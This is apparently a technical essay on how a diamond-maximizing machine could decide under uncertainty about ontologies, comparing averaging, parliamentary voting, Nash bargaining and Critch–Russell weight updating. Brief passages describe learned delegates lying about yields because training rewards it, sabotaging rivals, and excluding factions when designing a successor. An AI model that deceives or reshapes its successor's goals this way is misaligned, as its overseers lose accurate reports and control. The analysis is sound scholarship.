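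An agent that averages can favour the press even if the translation is doubtful. Let $t$ be the probability, if N is true, that nuclei with six protons are what the designers meant by carbon. The press then gains an expected $0.999 \times t \times 10$ tonnes, which is more than a gram once $t$ exceeds about one in ten million. Committing with the rule for ties and taking a majority vote both need a $t$ of about 0.001 before the press wins, because neither accounts for 10 tonnes being far more than a kilogram. But this sensitivity also makes averaging vulnerable to bad translations. A translation that counted some abundant smaller particle as carbon could dominate the choice just as C did.

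The utility function may also return no value for an ontology, as when Wei Dai's robot crashed. Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.99 to ontologies it can evaluate and 0.01 to one for which its utility is undefined. The weighted average then includes an undefined term for every policy, so the machine cannot choose. This would be true even if the probability were a billionth. The Nash product has the same problem unless the bargainers exclude that ontology. Committing to the most probable ontology avoids the problem unless that ontology is the undefined one, in which case no act is best.

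Replacing the undefined values with a constant would solve this, and any constant will do if the ontology has no defined values. But the choice of constant matters when the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching an undefined outcome. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a related case, in which some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions partway through a history. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, which requires a utility for histories that end, or as total ignorance about what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting it as a chance of death.

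In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, one action is always safe and gives a reward of 1, while another gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. Rewards count for half as much at each later step. The standard formula assigns zero value to the future after the interaction ends, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. If the agent instead ignored the chance of the interaction ending and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the dangerous action would be worth 2 and the agent would choose it. Valuing death at zero also affects the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work showing that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal.

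### The comparison with nihilism

Ethics has a similar debate about theories that give no reason to prefer any act. Ross distinguishes uniform theories, on which all options are equally good, from nihilism, on which no option has any value, not even equal value. Someone 99.9 per cent sure of a uniform theory should act on the remaining 0.1 per cent, for the same reason that $k$ dropped out of the machine's calculation. Nihilism is harder to set aside because it leaves value undefined. MacAskill (2013) argues in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* that this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to account for moral uncertainty when calculating expected value.

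Ross tried to avoid averaging. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.01 to a theory on which it is better to send a runaway trolley left, and 0.99 to nihilism. Ross concludes that she should send it left, because the first theory gives her a reason to and nihilism gives her no reason not to. MacAskill objects that this principle leads to cycles when theories rank only some of the options. Suppose one theory ranks x above y, a second ranks y above z, and a third ranks z above x, and on each theory the remaining option is incomparable with the other two. Ross's principle then favours x over y, y over z and z over x. MacAskill would apply the principle only when the other theories rank the two options as equally good, so it would not apply when the other theory is nihilism.

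Tarsney replies that Ross was wrong to assume that nihilism denies equality. Tarsney takes a definition from John Broome, under which two options are equally good if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and each is better than the same things. If nothing is better than anything else, every pair of options meets these conditions. The argument against nihilism then works. The cycle also disappears, because if a theory ranks x above y but z can't be compared with either, z is not equal to x.

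MacAskill's own solution, in the thesis chapter *Infectious Incomparability* (2014), is for the agent to work out what would be rational under each theory alone, and then combine the verdicts. Nihilism permits everything, so it has no effect on the result. This would also work for a machine with an undefined ontology, and seems better than filling the gaps with every possible number. MacAskill and colleagues show what can go wrong if any number may fill a gap. A decision-maker has credence 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in a view on which benefits to different people are incomparable. She can save a hundred lives or prevent one other person's headache. Preventing the headache could be worth a trillion on the second view, so an improbable theory again has extreme stakes. They prevent this by equalizing the variance of values across the two theories.

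These arguments only partly carry over to ontologies. Ross's argument depends on nihilism really giving no reason to favour either option. That also holds for an ontology that contains nothing of value, but not for a failed translation. In that case, the owners have a good reason to want the press running, and the machine has failed to represent that reason.

Tarsney raises another difficulty for Ross that matters less for machines. On one form of nihilism, only fundamental physical things exist, so there are no reasons or values, and presumably no principles of rational choice either. Someone who thinks this view is probably true must think that Ross's principle is probably false. A theory of nuclei and quantum fields has no such consequence for decision theory. It would threaten the machine's goal only if the machine also assumed that nothing counts unless it is fundamental, an assumption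 that the designers of the fundamental-carbon machine had built in by accident. Arbital suggests that people make a similar assumption when they learn that they consist of atoms and conclude that love or free will cannot exist.

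## Voting and bargaining among ontologies

When the machine averages, the 40 tonnes that process g would make under theory C outweigh everything the machine could make under A or B. Voting and bargaining start from the idea that an ontology's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of the yields under it.

### Delegates who believe in a lottery

In the parliament that Bostrom sketched, delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote. His example is someone who assigns 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism. Her parliament mostly serves her own interests but gives way on the issues that matter most to utilitarians. She might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

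An ordinary majority vote would not produce that concession, because the 90 egoist delegates can win without the other ten. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament will choose at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Every vote then seems to raise an option's chance of winning, so even a small minority has something to trade. In reality, the parliament always chooses the option with the most votes, so that an option with less support cannot win by luck.

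Suppose the diamond machine considers only theories A and B and has 51 delegates for A and 49 for B. If A's delegates know that the majority decides, they choose process a and make no deal. If the delegates believe that the lottery decides, and everyone votes for their favourite process, A's delegates expect 5.1 tonnes under A and B's delegates expect 4.9 under B. Process h makes 6 tonnes under both theories, so all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for it.

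Newberry and Ord call this rule proportional chances voting. Before voting, delegates may trade votes, propose new options or promise to support a compromise. The delegates believe a lottery will decide, but Newberry and Ord choose the option with the most votes, since a real lottery could select one that almost nobody supports. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but the designer of an imaginary one can stipulate that its delegates don't.

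Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 per cent to one that adds vertebrates, 10 per cent to one that adds all animals, and 20 per cent to one that bans pork. Under My Favourite Theory she should order the pork pie, and under My Favourite Option the linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose lentil curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it, though few would rank it first. This is a judgement about how the delegates would bargain, since the example doesn't specify how strong their preferences are.

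The diamond table does include them. With 40 delegates for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, voting for favourites produces a lottery of 40 per cent a, 35 per cent b and 25 per cent g. The expected yield is 4 tonnes if A is true, 3.5 if B is true and 10 if C is true. If A's and B's delegates all vote for h instead, the expected yield rises to 4.5 tonnes under each of their theories and to 14.5 under C, although C's delegates have conceded nothing. But when the clerk counts the votes, h wins by 75 to 25 and the machine runs it. C's delegates therefore had no chance of getting g, although they negotiated as if they had a one-in-four chance.

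### Bargaining from a disagreement point

A parliament of this kind still needs a rule for where the talks end. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and use the credence-weighted Nash formula. Maximizing its product of gains over the disagreement point is the same as maximizing

$$\sum_i p_i \ln\!\big(\mathbb{E}_i[u_i \mid x]-d_i\big),$$

where $x$ can be a lottery over policies and no ontology may end up below its disagreement point $d_i$. Dividing C's column by ten would not change the solution, because it would divide every product by the same amount. Splitting theory A into two identical versions would not change it either, because their exponents add up to the original one.

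No actual negotiation can break down inside a machine, so its designers have to choose the disagreement point, the outcome assumed if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result under each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with probability equal to the credence in that theory, and an outside default such as doing nothing. In the diamond table, the worst result and doing nothing both give zero.

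To bargain from zero, let the machine run process g with probability $\gamma$ and process h otherwise. The expected yield is then $6(1-\gamma)$ under A and B, and $6+34\gamma$ under C. The weighted product is highest when

$$\frac{0.75}{1-\gamma}=\frac{0.25\times 34}{6+34\gamma},$$

which gives $\gamma = 2/17$. Giving some probability to a or b would only lower the product. Starting from the lottery over favourites instead raises the chance of g to about 18 per cent. The table compares the results, with expected yields in tonnes.

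| Outcome | Lottery over processes | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for a favourite | 40% a, 35% b, 25% g | 4 | 3.5 | 10 |
| A's and B's delegates agree on h | 75% h, 25% g | 4.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Nash bargain from zero | 88% h, 12% g | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Nash bargain from the lottery | 82% h, 18% g | 4.9 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

The bargain from zero is better than the lottery over favourites under A and B, and no worse under C. C's delegates would do best to stay out of the talks and let the others agree on h. The Nash formula excludes this option because it covers only a single agreement among all the parties.

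### Every efficient compromise is a weighted sum

An outcome is efficient if no other lottery raises the expected yield under one theory without lowering it under another. Because the machine can mix policies at random, the set of expected yields it can achieve has no dents. At any efficient point, one can therefore lay a flat surface against the set so that everything achievable lies on one side. The tilt of that surface gives weights $w_i$, none of them negative, for which the compromise maximizes

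$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[u_i \mid x].$$

Committing, averaging and bargaining therefore differ only in the weights they give the theories, as long as each leads to an efficient outcome. Committing gives the favourite a weight of 1 and the others 0, while averaging uses the credences as weights. A Nash bargain has weights proportional to $p_i/(\mathbb{E}_i[u_i\mid x]-d_i)$, so a tonne counts for less under a theory that already gains a lot from the agreement.

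| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Bargaining from zero | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Bargaining from the lottery | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Both bargains put a weight of 0.15 on C, the weight at which g and h tie. Every mixture of g and h then has the same weighted sum, and the Nash formula picks one mixture.

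This weakens the claim that bargaining avoids exchange rates between theories. The bargain from zero gives the same weighted sums as averaging with a tonne under C worth about 0.53 tonnes under A or B. That figure came from the list of available processes, not from examining diamond under the two theories. This may be acceptable for Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, if there is no correct rate between them. It is hard to justify when C's 40 tonnes are ordinary diamond that the owners could sell.

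Newberry and Ord argue that averaging is bad at finding compromises. When two options are each excellent under one theory and barely acceptable under the other, averaging never selects a middle option below the straight line joining them, and seldom selects one just above it. But suppose A and B are equally credible, a and b each yield 10 tonnes under one theory and nothing under the other, as before, and a compromise process yields 4.5 tonnes under both. Tossing a coin between a and b gives an expected 5 tonnes under each theory. Nash bargaining would also reject the compromise if lotteries were allowed, so the case for the compromise depends on banning lotteries or disliking risk.

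### Risk between theories and risk within them

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find several advantages in bargaining. It doesn't require comparing value between theories, duplicates of a theory don't affect it, and an improbable theory with extreme stakes is somewhat less likely to determine the choice. It also favours options that are nearly the best under every theory. In one of their cases, one option is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. Bargaining selects the third whenever each theory has a credence between 0.3 and 0.7. However, if those numbers share a scale, averaging selects it over the same range.

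With only two options there is much less to bargain over. In her slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and very slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. If this person bargains from the lottery, they eat meat with 90 per cent probability, because no other lottery is better under both views. By the same formula, the machine that might destroy a warehouse of diamond under B, with credences of 0.51 and 0.49, would run the dangerous process with 51 per cent probability, regardless of the 1,000 tonnes at risk and the 10 tonnes to be gained.

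Gustafsson's argument about changing credences also counts against this kind of bargaining. Suppose the machine uses the test that is right 60 per cent of the time, and after each result it can choose only between the safe process, which yields 4 tonnes, and the gamble that the result favours. It takes the gamble with a probability of 0.6. Its expected yield is then 3.64 tonnes under either theory, which is less than the 4 tonnes it would get by always choosing the safe process.

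Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more troubled by how the formula treats risk. The logarithm makes an agent averse to differences between theories, but within each theory the agent still maximizes plain expected value. They imagine a donor, James, who is unsure whether poverty or animal suffering matters more and is drawn to splitting his budget. The Nash formula permits the split, but it equally permits a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause. Someone who wants to split a donation probably wouldn't accept the coin toss as a substitute. Greaves adds that the intuition for splitting is just as strong when the uncertainty is about facts, where the formula doesn't support hedging in this way.

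This difference matters even more for ontologies, because the line between two theories and one theory with an unknown constant can be arbitrary. Suppose physicists discover that B and C are the same theory with different values of a constant. The combined theory has a credence of 0.60. Within it, B's value has a probability of 7/12 and C's has 5/12, so every yield is as likely as before. But the machine now averages over the constant before it bargains, which makes g worth 16.7 tonnes under the combined theory and h worth 6. Bargaining from zero then gives a lottery of 40 per cent a and 60 per cent g. The safe process h, which previously had a probability of 88 per cent, is never run, because physicists have changed how they describe their uncertainty. An averaging machine would run g under either description.

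In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published article, they conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. For ontologies with a shared measure of value, the earlier verdict seems closer to the truth.

### Options that nobody chooses

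The Nash formula itself does not depend on irrelevant options. If the machine's designers remove a process that the bargain would not have used, the solution stays the same as long as the disagreement point does too. But when the lottery is the disagreement point, removing such a process often changes that point.

If process b in the diamond example breaks down permanently, B's delegates vote for h, the best remaining process under B. The lottery becomes 40 per cent a, 35 per cent h and 25 per cent g. This lottery is already efficient, so the delegates have nothing to bargain over and it becomes the final outcome. Losing b therefore lowers the chance of h from 82 per cent to 35 per cent, even though the machine would not have run b under any of the original bargains.

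Bargaining from the worst available result has a similar weakness. Adding a process that makes nothing, and that would destroy 10 tonnes of existing diamond if C were true, lowers the disagreement point under C to −10. Avoiding that loss now counts as a large gain for C, so the machine always runs h instead of giving g a 12 per cent chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst result among only the efficient options, which fixes this case. Their example is a grant-maker whose choice among three serious applications should not depend on a fourth that proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. They note that averaging with rescaled values has the same problem and can be fixed in much the same way.

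The solution also depends on how many decisions the agent considers at once. In another of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a budget either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table shows the value of each combination of choices, first under utilitarianism and then under common-sense morality.

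| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each question separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is zero on both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the same dilemma for parliaments. Separate votes can produce a series of decisions that every delegate considers worse than another available series, but a single vote on all future decisions would be hopelessly complicated.

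Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both questions at once, so she should. No human can settle a plan for the rest of her life, so the all-inclusive decision isn't one of her options. This is reasonable for people, whose ability to plan doesn't change much. But a machine given more memory could consider more decisions together, so its compromise between theories might change even if its evidence and goal stayed the same.

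### Dividing resources by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues want to justify the common practice among donors of dividing a budget between causes according to their credence in the theories that favour each. In their version of bargaining, every theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources set by the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The disagreement point is what happens if they all spend separately.

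Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If she splits her money between the two, the effects cancel out and the split is worth nothing on either theory. Under their formula, spending everything on bed nets against malaria is worth 3 on both theories, so the theories' representatives sign a contract to buy bed nets.

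The diamond machine can also divide its resources if yields are proportional to the carbon each process receives. Without a contract, 40 per cent of the carbon goes to process a, 35 per cent to b and 25 per cent to g. The machine then makes 4 tonnes under A, 3.5 under B and 10 under C. These are the same figures as in the lottery, but now the machine is certain to make the amount for the true theory. The representatives can then agree to put most of the carbon through h. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula without credences as exponents, which gives h 80 per cent of the carbon and g 20 per cent. The machine then makes at least 4.8 tonnes whichever theory is true.

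Leaving out the exponents changes little in their own examples, but it brings back the problem of how to count theories. If C splits into two versions with identical yields, its gain enters the product twice, and g's share of the carbon rises from 20 to 24 per cent. With credences as exponents, g's share would stay at 18 per cent.

When a choice can't be divided, each representative holds a lottery ticket instead. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this to someone who has a 10 per cent credence that he should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and a 90 per cent credence that he must not. The representatives have nothing to trade, so he would push the man with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version in which the agent does whatever the lottery was most likely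 to select, so the diamond machine would run h.

A result from Kaczmarek and colleagues helps with the machine that values only fundamental carbon. The representative of F, the simulation hypothesis with a credence of 0.001, owns a thousandth of the resources and spends it on messages to whoever runs the computer. The representative of N, the ontology of nuclei and quantum fields, is indifferent, and their rule lets an indifferent representative use its share however it likes. The machine may therefore use almost all of its resources to keep the press running, although the rule does not favour doing so.

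Their reasons for rejecting averaging do not apply well to ontologies. They argue that factual uncertainty differs from ethical uncertainty because factual outcomes usually share a scale, such as money at a casino, and because someone uncertain about ethics should look for a good compromise instead of a good gamble. By that argument, averaging is more suitable when the uncertainty is about matter. Treating theories as owners also makes more sense in ethics, where each theory is a view about what is worth doing. Theory C is a hypothesis about carbon, and it is hard to see why that should entitle it to a quarter of the supply.

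### Delegates that learn

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built early versions of such delegates as learning agents. The experiments use small grid worlds in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent throws a switch or pushes a large man onto the track. Each ethical theory has an equal budget of votes for an episode, and the program multiplies each theory's votes by the credence assigned to that theory. The action with the highest weighted total wins. They call this Nash voting, after the equilibrium in which no voter can gain by changing only its own strategy. It differs from Nash bargaining.

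The delegates learned to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, each cast all its votes for its favourite action, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When an episode contained two consecutive problems, the delegates sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people at stake began to affect the outcome.

Another experiment included a compromise option, throwing the switch, which scored −2 under utilitarianism and −1 under deontology. Deontology here counted only harms the agent causes. Pushing the man scored −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology. Doing nothing scored 0 under deontology and minus the number of people on the track under utilitarianism. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting chose the switch only when the delegates had trained without knowing which theory they would face, and then only occasionally.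 A parliament like this would be a poor way to get the diamond machine to run process h.

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative, variance voting, takes the votes directly from each theory's values after rescaling them to have equal variance. Under this method, the agent chose the switch when the credences were fairly close. But adding a doomsday button, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, made the agent choose to do nothing more often, although neither theory ever favoured pressing the button. The diamond machine has the same problem. With the original four processes, variance voting selects h. If the designers add a fifth that would destroy 100 tonnes under A or B and do nothing under C, the rescaling shrinks the differences between the other processes under A and B, and variance voting selects g instead.

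They also recommend MacAskill's earlier proposal to average over any theories whose values are comparable and only then vote. If a tonne of diamond has the same value under A, B and C, averaging leaves the diamond machine's parliament with only one voter.

Recent experiments have had language models discuss moral questions with each other. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in debates about 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. The pairs agreed immediately in 53 to 66 per cent of cases, and 9 to 17 per cent of the debates ended without agreement after four rounds. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discuss a moral scenario, try to agree on how acceptable a decision was, and then each rate it privately. The models in these experiments can change their minds, whereas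 Bostrom's delegates trade votes on behalf of fixed theories. Persuasion would be a fault in a parliament of ontologies, because if A's delegates persuaded C's delegates, C would lose its influence even though the machine's credence in C was still 0.25.

Delegates may also lie. If C's delegates claimed that process h makes nothing under C, the bargain from zero would raise the chance of g from 12 to 25 per cent and the true expected yield under C from 10 to 14.5 tonnes. Newberry and Ord mention a theorem that most voting systems reward this kind of misrepresentation, and they suggest stipulating that the delegates don't know this. A machine that computes every yield itself doesn't need this stipulation, but one with separately trained delegates can't rely on it, because training rewards lying when lying works. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a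 delegate might create high-stakes situations for its rivals to make them use up their votes.

A coalition may also break up when the machine builds a successor. Suppose the machine is designing a replacement that will run many more batches, and its delegates decide by majority which theories the replacement will represent. Under the bargain from the lottery, the yield is about 4.9 tonnes per batch under either A or B. If the 75 delegates for A and B vote to leave C out, the replacement's bargain will be between A and B alone. It will run h about 96 per cent of the time and a otherwise, for an average yield of about 6.2 tonnes under A and 5.8 under B. In the next generation, A's delegates hold 40 of the 75 remaining seats and can vote to exclude B, which raises the yield under A to 10 tonnes and leaves a machine that commits to theory A.

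Belief in the lottery would protect C for a while, since delegates who expected a random choice of successor would rather keep the compromise than risk exclusion. But the delegates are designing the successor's decision procedure, so they would almost certainly notice that the option with the most votes wins. It would be safer to bargain once and write the resulting weights into the successor, which would then have no factions that could exclude each other. The delegates would also have to agree on how the weights should change with new evidence, and delegates who believe different theories of matter expect different evidence.

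## Bargaining between ontologies that predict different facts

Unlike delegates for two ethical theories, who can agree about every fact and still value the outcomes differently, delegates for two theories of matter disagree about the facts. Each expects the next experiment to turn out as its own theory predicts, so the two can make a bet that both expect to win.

### A bet on an instrument

Suppose the diamond machine considers only theories A and B, whose delegates have equal weight. It can run process a, process b or the safe process, h. It also has an instrument that gives a high reading with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Each delegate agrees to give up control if the other's prediction comes true. The table compares the expected tonnes under this plan and two others.

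| Plan | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Always run h | 6 | 6 |
| Toss a coin between a and b | 5 | 5 |
| Run a after a high reading and b after a low one | 9 | 9 |

Both delegates prefer the bet. Two ethical delegates who valued the processes as these two do, but agreed about the instrument, could not make this deal. If both assigned probability $q$ to a high reading, the bet would be worth $10q$ to one and $10(1-q)$ to the other. For both to do better than 6, $q$ would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.4.

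If an instrument's reading favours the true theory with probability $t$, a bet on that reading yields an expected $10t$ tonnes under either theory. The delegates for A and B therefore accept the bet only if $t$ is above 0.6, and otherwise stay with process h.

### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell (2017) studied bets of this kind between people who share a machine in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

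A robot that puts fixed weights on its owners' interests cannot follow this plan. If Alice's share is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her share is above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob does. A parliament of ontologies with fixed seats would have the same fault. With fixed equal weights, the machine would run process h even after a high reading, because process a would still be worth 10 to A's delegate and nothing to B's.

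Critch and Russell proved which policies are efficient when the parties have different beliefs. The agent starts with a weight $w_j$ for each party $j$. After taking actions $a$ and observing $o$, it chooses the next act $x$ that maximizes

$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o\mid a)\;\mathbb{E}_j[u_j\mid o,a,x].$$

Here $P_j(o\mid a)$ is the probability that party $j$ originally gave to those observations, given those actions. The agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an act serves that party, and it gives more weight to parties whose beliefs predicted what it saw.

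The proof uses the fact that every efficient compromise maximizes some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, which holds for whole plans as well as single acts. Imagine that a secret coin toss selects Alice with probability $w_1$ and Bob with probability $w_2$. The world then works as the selected person believes, and that person's utility function is the one to maximize. A plan's expected value in this world is the weighted sum, so a plan is efficient if and only if it is the best plan there for some choice of weights. An agent in that world could not see the coin, so it would use Bayes's rule to learn from its observations how the coin landed.

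When the parties share the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the weights never change. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem covers this case, and under it the parties should maximize a fixed weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Ethical delegates who agree about the facts are in the same situation.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent that serves two owners with different beliefs and ran it on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first owner wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. When every move did succeed, the agent started towards goal 2, but each success multiplied the first owner's weight relative to the second's by 1.25, or by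 about six over eight moves, and the agent then turned towards goal 1. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and could never recover. A delegate for a theory of matter should therefore allow for faulty instruments, or a single bad reading could eliminate a true theory.

Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing owner would expect at each step, since an owner with nothing left to gain might want to end the arrangement. Goal 2's owner stayed hopeful until the agent turned, and then the owner's expectations fell sharply. Imagined delegates can't leave, but they might try to renegotiate. After a run of low readings, A's delegate would blame bad luck and want its old weight back, and the machine would have to hold it to the original agreement.

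### Credences as starting weights

Dividing each weight by the total, so that the weights again add up to 1, gives

$$w_j'=\frac{w_j\,P_j(o\mid a)}{\sum_k w_k\,P_k(o\mid a)}.$$

If the starting weights are the machine's credences, this reweighting is Bayes's rule and the new weights are its new credences. With the original credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in A, B and C, a reading that has a probability of 0.2 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.6 under C changes the weights to 0.24, 0.31 and 0.45. A parliament with these weights makes the same choices as a machine that averages, both before and after the reading, so the delegates' bet is equivalent to learning from an experiment.

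The two can differ when utilities lack a common scale, because the starting weights then need not equal the credences. The bargain from zero, for example, gave A, B and C weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. If the designers write these weights into the machine and let them change with the evidence, the same reading changes them to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The weight on C is still below the credence in C, but a tonne under C counts for about 0.53 tonnes under A both before and after the reading. This exchange rate stays fixed because each weight is a credence multiplied by an exchange rate, and evidence changes only the credence.

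A machine that instead bargained afresh after the reading would use the new credences. Its bargain from zero would value a tonne under C at about 0.22 tonnes under A, although the reading gave no information about what diamond is worth. This seems to be why bargaining after each result did worse than the safe process in the case with the 60 per cent test. Suppose the delegates instead bargain once, before the test, over plans that cover both results. A's favourite plan is to gamble only if the result favours A, which is worth 4.6 tonnes under A and 2.8 under B. B's favourite is the reverse. A coin toss between the two plans gives 3.7 tonnes under each theory. With that coin toss as the starting point for the bargain, the delegates agree to run the safe process whatever the result, and get 4 tonnes.

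Committing fits the same formula. A machine that commits permanently to theory A gives it a weight of 1, and no reading that A allows can lower that weight. My Favourite Theory moves all the weight from A to B when B becomes more probable, whereas Bayes's rule does so only if the evidence rules A out. This sudden switch can leave an agent with a plan that is worse under every theory.

Gustafsson suggests that a slightly stronger version of his ban on such plans may be as close as one can get to maximizing expected moral value without comparing value between theories. Critch and Russell's theorem implies that this stronger ban comes very close. If the agent can mix plans at random, any plan that satisfies the ban is one that an averaging agent would follow with some fixed set of weights. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement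 learning* that a policy that serves only one party is also efficient, but nobody would expect two nations to agree to it.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Some economists and philosophers doubt that a bet is an improvement just because everyone wants it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that a neutral observer need not defer to a shared preference if people hold it for different reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity. It can arise even among rational people, because two people can have good reasons to disagree about both probabilities and values, and those disagreements can cancel out so that both want the same bet.

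Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each should prefer to fight if his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Both men believe their chance is at least 85 per cent. They can't both be right, and if each man's chance is really one half, the duel is worth −2 to each.

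Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require society to respect unanimity only between options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted average of individuals' probabilities, and its utility function a weighted sum of individuals' utility functions. Society combines beliefs and values separately, and can reject an option that everyone prefers. The three also report that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa favoured a similar procedure for experts who each supply both a utility function and a set of probabilities.

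The diamond machine would make a mistake if it followed this procedure. Suppose process a always makes 10 tonnes of grey crystal and process b always makes 10 tonnes of clear crystal. If A is true, grey crystal is diamond and clear crystal is not, and if B is true, the reverse holds. Process h makes 6 tonnes of a crystal that is diamond under both theories. Averaging the predictions gives a high reading a probability of one half. Averaging the utility functions makes each tonne of grey or clear crystal worth half a tonne of diamond. The bet on the instrument then scores 5 and process h scores 6, so the machine chooses h and ignores its instrument, even though the bet would yield an expected 9 tonnes of diamond whichever theory is true.

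The two averages go wrong because they treat predictions and values as independent. Half of the total weight goes to combinations in which one theory's predictions are correct and the other theory's definition of diamond applies. But if A is true, its predictions are correct and grey crystal is diamond, so a high reading is evidence for both. If the ontologies share no states, the mixed combinations may not have a value, because B's utility function can't evaluate a state that exists only in A.

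A milder test, from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), gives the same wrong answer. It accepts a deal only if everyone involved would still prefer it under some single shared belief. Trading an apple for a banana passes because it depends only on tastes. A start-up founder who is 90 per cent sure of success can also sell a share to an investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent, since both would want the deal at either probability. The test rejects a bet between Ann, who thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill, who thinks the chance is 1/3. The machine's plan is simply to run an experiment and act on the result, but the test would reject it too, because no shared probability for a high reading makes both delegates prefer the bet to process h.

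They use the test because a unanimous conclusion loses much of its appeal if somebody must have reasoned badly to reach it. In a parliament of ontologies, everyone knows from the start that all but one of the delegates are wrong. This is harmless because a delegate for a false theory has nothing real to lose. If A is false, A's delegate loses only diamond that would have existed under A, and the owners are no poorer. In the duel, by contrast, a man who was wrong about his chances dies, and his death is just as bad as if he had been right. Ann, too, still needs her dollar if she is wrong about oil.

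### Predictions and values that are right together

Critch noticed the same difference when he interpreted the imaginary coin in the proof. One could treat the weights as beliefs about a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. For Alice and Bob, he calls this hidden fact "merely a fiction". A red cake shows that Alice predicted better, but not that her enjoyment of cake matters more than Bob's. For the diamond machine, however, the hidden fact is a real one, namely which theory of matter is true.

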